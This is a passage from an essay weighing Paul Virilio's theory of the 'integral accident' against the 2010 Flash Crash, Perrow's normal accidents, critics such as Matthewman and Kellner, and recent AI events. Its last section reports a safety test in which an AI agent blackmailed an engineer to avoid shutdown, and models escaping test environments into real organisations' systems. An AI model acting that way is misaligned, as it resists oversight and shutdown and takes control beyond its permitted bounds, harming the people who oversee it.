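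Virilio supports this idea by arguing that science depends on experiments, but that some are now too dangerous to run. His first example is the first atomic test, in New Mexico in 1945, when he says nobody really knew how far the chain reaction would go. His second is the scientist Otto Rössler's 2008 accusation that physicists at CERN, near Geneva, were risking a black hole with their new particle collider. Both examples are weaker than they look, because physicists had calculated before the 1945 test that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and the CERN physicists could point out that cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions for billions of years without harm. Virilio is right that nobody can run an experiment whose failure would destroy the laboratory and everything around it, but scientists can sometimes learn about such risks from theory or from nature.

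Virilio discusses genetics at more length in *L'Accident génétique* (Virilio and Sina, 2000), a dialogue with the artist and architect Adrien Sina. He calls the genetic accident and eugenics the great questions of the new century. In physics, he says, people quickly learned what kind of accident to expect, but in biology they have only the uninformative word "monster". Sina replies that all humans are monsters in this sense, because without genetic accidents life would never have got beyond single cells. This is a serious difficulty because, unlike a shipwreck, a mutation may be harmful, harmless or useful, and biologists often cannot tell which until later.

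Virilio mostly feared that genetic engineering would succeed. He imagined a "genetic bomb" that had not yet gone off in 2010. Engineers would produce people who needed less food, water and oxygen, and the rest of humanity would become the new savages. That would be a grave injustice, but it would follow from a plan that worked. A more ordinary genetic accident occurred in Paris in 2002, when doctors found that a gene therapy for a severe immune disorder had given a child leukaemia. The inserted gene had landed beside another that promotes cancer. Like a shipwreck, this was a local accident that a new technique had made possible.

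### The museum and the university

Virilio proposed exhibiting accidents so that people would be less exposed to them, a play on the French verb *exposer*, which means both "to exhibit" and "to expose". He had been asking for a museum of accidents since 1986, and came closest to getting one with *Ce qui arrive* ("what happens" or "what is coming"), an exhibition at the Fondation Cartier in Paris from 29 November 2002 to 30 March 2003.

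Virilio conceived the show with the curator Leanne Sacramone and wrote much of the catalogue, which appeared in English as *Unknown Quantity*. The exhibition showed accidents through photographs, films, webcams and video installations. According to Redhead's introduction to Virilio's essay, the catalogue covers earthquakes, air crashes, the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the attacks of 11 September and controlled demolitions of tall buildings.

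The difficulty with the plan is that a gallery full of disaster films might do the same harm as television. In the same essay, Virilio complains that television shows catastrophes endlessly, that this blinds people as effectively as Soviet censorship did, and that coverage of terrorism encourages imitation. He had told Sina that he wanted an "intelligence" of negative phenomena, not a gallery of horrors, and he welcomed UNESCO's listing of Auschwitz and Hiroshima as World Heritage sites as a step towards such an intelligence. In 2008 he said that artists were best able to convey the tragic side of progress, and that the aim was to make people face up to accidents without frightening them. But visitors who see images of a plane crash still need someone to explain what caused it.

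The "university of disaster", from the title of Virilio's 2007 book, comes closer to explaining this. Virilio told Mercier that the first European universities grew up after the great fear of the year 1000, although he granted that this fear was somewhat exaggerated. He argued that a new fear, about ecology, called for a new university that would bring all the disciplines together to study acceleration. It would treat the financial crisis as a crash test of progress and learn from it as car makers learn from wrecked cars. Mercier objected that this time there were real people in the car, and Virilio agreed. When Mercier asked what the university would teach, Virilio spoke of studying the tempo of future societies but offered no courses or methods.

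Air-crash investigators already do something like the work of a university of disaster. They collect the wreckage, publish the causes and recommend changes, and flying has become much safer. This works because aircraft of the same type keep flying, so the lessons apply to later flights. An accident that happened everywhere at once would leave nobody outside it to investigate, so the university would have to work mainly from smaller failures and near misses.

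In his search for a model, Virilio misjudged Singularity University, which opened in 2009 at a NASA site in California to promote rapidly accelerating technologies. In 2010 he told Richard that this "university of the singularity" was promising because its founders stressed limits and finitude. Its name refers to a predicted point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence.

The museum and the university make sense only if people can still do something about the accident. When *Le Monde* asked Virilio in 2008 whether he believed in chaos, he said he did not, and that he did not think the worst was unavoidable. He said that to believe otherwise would be "intellectual arrogance" (in Armitage's translation), and he set absolute hope against absolute fear. Earlier in the interview he had said that major accidents are not contingent. The two statements are compatible if he meant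 that a fast, connected world is bound to have large accidents, but that people can affect how bad they are. They are harder to reconcile with his 1997 forecast that only an integral accident could stop technical modernity.

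## How well does the idea stand up to criticism and to real events?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 6% in five minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. In *Le Grand Accélérateur* (2010), translated in 2012 as *The Great Accelerator*, Virilio treated this "Flash Crash" as a forerunner of the integral accident. The sociologist Steve Matthewman used the same crash to argue against him in *Accidentology* (2013). The crash is a good test of Virilio's idea because computers did most of the trading and investigators later reconstructed the events second by second.

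### The Flash Crash

Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash for nearly five months. They published their main findings, part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, on 30 September 2010. According to the passages that TraderPlanet reprints, the main share indices had already lost over 4% that day before the crash began. Investors were worried about Greek debt.

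At 2.32 p.m. a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of American shares. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the firm wanted to protect itself against a further fall in the market. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The firm had taken more than five hours to complete an earlier sale of the same size, but this one took about twenty minutes.

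The sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes what happened next in *How to Make Money in Microseconds*, an article in the London Review of Books. At first, high-speed trading programs bought the contracts. Their owners did not want to hold many of them, so from about 2.41 the programs began selling, largely to one another. In fourteen seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The fund manager's program set its pace by volume, so this trading made it sell faster. At 9% of volume, it had to sell about 2,400 more contracts to keep pace with those trades alone.

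At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to rise. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by then. It sold the other 40,000 or so by 2.51, while the market was recovering, so the size of the order cannot explain the crash by itself.

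By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many trading systems had shut down automatically, and people stopped others by hand, some fearing a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent, while shares in the auction house Sotheby's jumped from about $34 to $99,999.99. Dealers had posted these placeholder prices only because the rules required them to quote something. Most prices were back near their earlier level by about 3 p.m. The Dow Jones index had been down nearly 1,000 points, but MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that it ended the day down 348.

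Matthewman's account mostly agrees with the official one. He says that about a trillion dollars disappeared and mostly came back, which is roughly right for a fall of 6% in a market worth around $15 trillion. He also says the episode lasted half an hour, which fits if it began with the selling program. But he calls it the biggest single-day fall, which is true only of the points lost at the day's low. By the close the Dow was down about 3%, far less than on the worst day of the 1987 crash.

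The Flash Crash was nearly simultaneous across American markets, and one failure set off another. But it did not spread around the world or do much damage outside finance, so it was not an integral accident. Virilio claims that it pointed towards one.

### Can people stop the next one?

Matthewman infers from the crash that people can halt and repair such systems, and the five-second pause is good evidence for this. In June 2010, the SEC also approved rules that stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price has moved by 10% in the previous five minutes (CNNMoney, 2010).

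Stopping also did harm. In the futures market everyone stopped and resumed trading together, but in the share market each firm withdrew on its own, which is why the buyers vanished. According to the official lessons reprinted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010), one firm's withdrawal may hardly matter, but many at once can bring the market down. Stopping is therefore a safeguard only if somebody coordinates it.

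Virilio could answer that containing one crash does not rule out a larger one, and that a safeguard is also an invention with its own original accident. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its share markets for the day after a fall of 7%. Investors who feared being locked in hurried to sell, the markets closed early on two of the first four days, and the regulator dropped the rule. This supports Virilio on safeguards, but it also supports Matthewman, since officials undid their mistake in less than a week.

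Matthewman's inference has a more serious limit. The Chicago exchange could pause the futures market because it ran that market, but nobody ran the whole network of loans that failed in 2008. A five-second pause also would not have fixed the bad mortgages.

However, Virilio's answer means that no crash can count against his idea, because it treats a contained crash as a forerunner of the integral accident and an uncontained one as the accident itself. To support the idea, he would need evidence that fast crashes are getting larger or harder to stop, and later crashes do not provide it. In October 2016, for example, the pound lost about 9% against the dollar within minutes and soon regained most of it.

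Matthewman also argues that ownership and regulation matter as well as speed. The London Review of Books article supports this point. On the old New York trading floor, official dealers could see other people's unfilled orders, and in return they had to keep trading with their own money when buyers were scarce. Electronic trading removed most of this privilege and duty. By 2010 a dealer could meet the remaining duty by offering to buy at one cent. The SEC banned such offers later that year, which dealt with the absurd prices without slowing trading.

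Ownership also determines who is fast. A signal took about 16 milliseconds to travel the 800 miles from Chicago to the New York exchange's computers in New Jersey, so firms paid up to $10,000 a month to keep a single rack of equipment beside those computers. This fits poorly with Virilio's view that instant transmission had made place unimportant. He could reply, correctly, that the firms wanted the place only for its speed. But speed then depends on who can pay for it, and Virilio offers little on that subject.

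Matthewman also argues that no accident affects everyone equally. After the Flash Crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their level just before. An investor who had sold at half the earlier price got nothing back because the loss was below that threshold. Most people who owned no shares lost nothing.

Virilio could accept this inequality, since an accident can expose everybody without harming everybody equally. But the inequality is important because it helps to explain the recovery. Prices rose again because some investors still had money and saw bargains. An accident that ruined everyone at once would leave nobody able to buy, so it would have to be a different kind of event from the Flash Crash as well as a larger one.

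### Perrow's normal accidents

Like Virilio, the American sociologist Charles Perrow started from the accident at Three Mile Island. He wrote a paper on it for the presidential commission that investigated it, and developed his theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow argued that we should expect serious failures in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and tightly coupled if it has so little slack that one step follows another before anyone can intervene.

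At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. From another instrument, they concluded that there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency supply. Each error was small and understandable, but together they caused part of the core to melt.

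Perrow called accidents "normal" when they come from the way a system is built, even if they are rare. This resembles Virilio's original accident, but Perrow distinguished between technologies by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill the other classes carry on. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power while keeping air travel and making it safer. Virilio's formula applies equally to every invention, so it offers no basis for such choices.

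Perrow's theory also explains the Flash Crash better. The selling program and the high-speed traders interacted in ways neither side's programmers had planned, and other programs tied the price of futures closely to the price of shares. The five-second pause worked because it restored some slack. Critics of Perrow have complained that complexity and coupling are hard to measure, but an engineer can at least look for places where a system lacks slack. It is much less clear how an engineer could act on Virilio's claim that the accident has become "absolute".

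Virilio draws attention to accidents that spread from one system to another, and to the part that television and shared panic play in them, whereas Perrow's main cases are single plants, ships and aircraft. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. The fault reached many countries within about an hour and caused failures in unrelated industries. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Except for the synchronised emotion, the outage fits Virilio's description better than the Flash Crash did. But it fell well short of stopping technical modernity, since the update affected less than 1% of Windows computers and most services were working again within days.

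Perrow did not think his own theory covered every disaster. In *The Meltdown Was Not an Accident* (2010), he argued that the 2008 crisis was not a normal accident, because bankers and officials had taken risks they had good reason to recognise. If he was right, Virilio's "perfect" integral accident resulted largely from decisions, which is close to Matthewman's point about ownership and regulation.

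### Sociology, capital and the "world system"

Steve Redhead, who took Virilio's theory of accidents more seriously than most sociologists did, argued in 2006 that it amounted to an aesthetics. He saw Virilio as an artist and a critic of the art of technology, who could exhibit catastrophes but whose claims were too general to explain why systems fail. Redhead wanted a sociology of the accident that would study the failures themselves. He suggested examining 11 September 2001 as a failure of intelligence, airport security and air defence as well as an attack. He also warned that displaying disasters can encourage a ghoulish fascination with them.

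The attacks of September 11, 2001 show how Virilio's approach differs from Redhead's in practice. Virilio was interested in how the attacks looked to a worldwide audience and in the difficulty of telling an attack from an accident. Redhead's approach leads to questions that an investigator could answer, such as why security staff let the hijackers carry knives on board. Virilio's question still has some value, but answering it would not have stopped the hijackers from boarding.

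In *Virilio, War, and Technology*, Douglas Kellner objects to Virilio's view of technology as a whole. He grants that Virilio is a powerful critic of military technology, but argues that Virilio treats all other technology on the same model. Kellner finds this one-sided because it leaves out how people might use computers for democratic ends. He sees technology as "a contested terrain" on which companies, governments and citizens struggle for control, and complains that Virilio neglects capital and offers no politics that could change anything.

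The charge of one-sidedness is only a limited objection to the integral accident. A ship that brings grain to a hungry city can still sink, and the internet's benefits do not show that it cannot fail. Kellner's own hopes have also dated. In the late 1990s, he contrasted the old military capitalism with a softer and more ecological "Microsoft capitalism". His point about capital is a stronger objection, because Virilio blamed speed for much of what the clothing manufacturer and the banks of 2008 did for money.

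Rhuthmos' *Réflexions sur une rythmique de l'apocalypse* (2010), the most hostile of the three, is a critique of Virilio's January 2009 radio interview, written as a letter to a friend. The writer accuses Virilio of technical determinism, the belief that machines determine what happens to a society, and of an apocalyptic rhetoric that comes from religion. Virilio had said in the interview that ubiquity and instantaneity, once attributes of the divine, were becoming attributes of economic power. The writer likens this to a preacher denouncing new Towers of Babel.

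A religious tone doesn't make a forecast false, but the letter also makes factual arguments. It points out that the final crash had not come more than two years after the financial crisis began, and that the world was feeding 6.7 billion people, literacy was rising, and birth rates were falling almost everywhere. The letter, dated 28 January 2010, was a little premature. Within four months, Greece needed an international rescue and the Flash Crash had happened. Virilio had also never given a date for the integral accident, so its absence over two years could hardly refute him.

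The letter's better argument is that there may be no single "world system" to crash. According to Rhuthmos, Virilio mistakes a metaphor for a real thing, deduces that the thing must fail, and never explains why faster interaction should be harmful in itself. That last complaint is slightly unfair, because Virilio did describe how feedback between fast computers can make a disturbance grow. The argument about the world system is harder to answer, because banks, airlines and power stations depend on one another to very different degrees. A failure in one reaches another only through some particular connection, so anyone who forecasts a worldwide chain reaction has to say what the connections are.

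### From trading programs to AI

Virilio worried early on that machines would take over decisions because people were too slow. In *Speed and Politics* (1977) he wrote that the superpowers had fifteen minutes' warning of a nuclear attack in 1962, and that Soviet missiles in Cuba threatened to cut this to thirty seconds for the Americans. He expected the warning time to keep shrinking until automatic defences replaced the head of state's judgement. He later said something similar about program trading, and Kellner notes his fear that machines were also coming to see for people. But the mathematician Norbert Wiener had already warned in 1960 that a machine might act too fast for people to stop it.

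The philosopher Yuk Hui cites Wiener's warning in *Algorithmic Catastrophe* (2015), which begins with Virilio's original accident rather than the integral one. Hui argues that people have long used reason to protect themselves from chance, and in doing so have built a "second nature" of technology mixed with the natural world. This second nature produces chance events of its own, such as the nuclear disaster at Fukushima. Aristotle distinguished luck from *automaton*, what happens by itself, and Hui thinks automation is now creating a new kind of luck. While Virilio found the accident in the object from the moment of its invention, Hui puts more weight on what happens unexpectedly when automatic processes run and interact.

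Hui's examples include the Flash Crash and the principle behind Amazon's cloud computing service that "everything fails". The second is nearly the opposite of an integral accident, because engineers who expect every part to fail can arrange for the others to keep working. Hui nevertheless argued in a talk, *On Algorithmic Catastrophe*, that when algorithms are intertwined, an accident can easily become the failure of a whole system. This can happen, but it is not inevitable. Min recounts in *Systemic failures and organizational risk* that on 1 August 2012, dormant code at the trading firm Knight Capital unexpectedly became active and sent out millions of mistaken orders. The firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes and soon lost its independence, but the accident stayed local and the markets kept operating.

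Hui does not expect a final accident either. UMBAU's *Resilient Models. Training on Volatility* quotes his phrase for the present condition, "catastrophe without apocalypse", by which he means that catastrophes keep happening but the system continues. In a 2019 e-flux interview, *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century*, he adds that machine learning can absorb unexpected events and make them useful, as a living organism can. A trading program might learn from one crash to behave better in the next, provided that the two crashes are similar and the program's owner survives the first. If Hui is right, frequent small failures may make a system stronger, which would make them poor evidence that a total failure is coming.

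Other writers have applied Virilio's ideas directly to AI. In *The velocity of war and why faster isn't always smarter*, Andy Owen, a former British intelligence officer, uses Virilio's account of speed and war to argue that the race to develop AI is not worth the risk. Shahnaz Bashir, who studies AI-generated media at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, gives more attention to the accident. In *How a French philosopher's warnings about speed and power*, published in The Conversation on 4 November 2026, Bashir takes three ideas from Virilio: every technology brings a new accident, speed takes away time to think, and globally connected systems can fail everywhere at once.

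Bashir's examples mostly illustrate the first idea. The version published in Fortune as *A dead French philosopher who lived through World War II* (2026) opens with a safety test in which an AI agent made by Anthropic blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. It then describes criminals who have used AI agents for extortion and to break into banks, and models that escaped from their test environments into the systems of real organisations. The blackmail took place in an invented scenario and harmed nobody. It could count as an original accident of AI agents, discovered through simulation as Virilio hoped such accidents would be. The extortion was deliberate, so it is an accident only in Virilio's loosest sense. The escaped models come closest to what he feared, because a failure in one place had effects elsewhere, but they did not set off a worldwide chain of failures.

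A run of breakdowns later that month looked more like the third idea. *Why is Everything Breaking?* reports that a Microsoft outage stopped 430 million people in 70 countries from working for a day, and that almost immediately afterwards the American aviation authority grounded every flight in the country for several hours. Officials eventually blamed the second failure on a newly installed fibre-optic cable. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked. If there was no link, they were two separate accidents in the same week.

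Local accidents in different places may be indirectly connected. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing* (2026), Adam Segal suggests that organisations are rushing to fix their systems and inadvertently breaking them. AI has been finding software flaws quickly, which gives many organisations a reason to rush at the same time. Local accidents could then become more common worldwide without any of them causing another. Virilio's definition of the integral accident does not cover this case.
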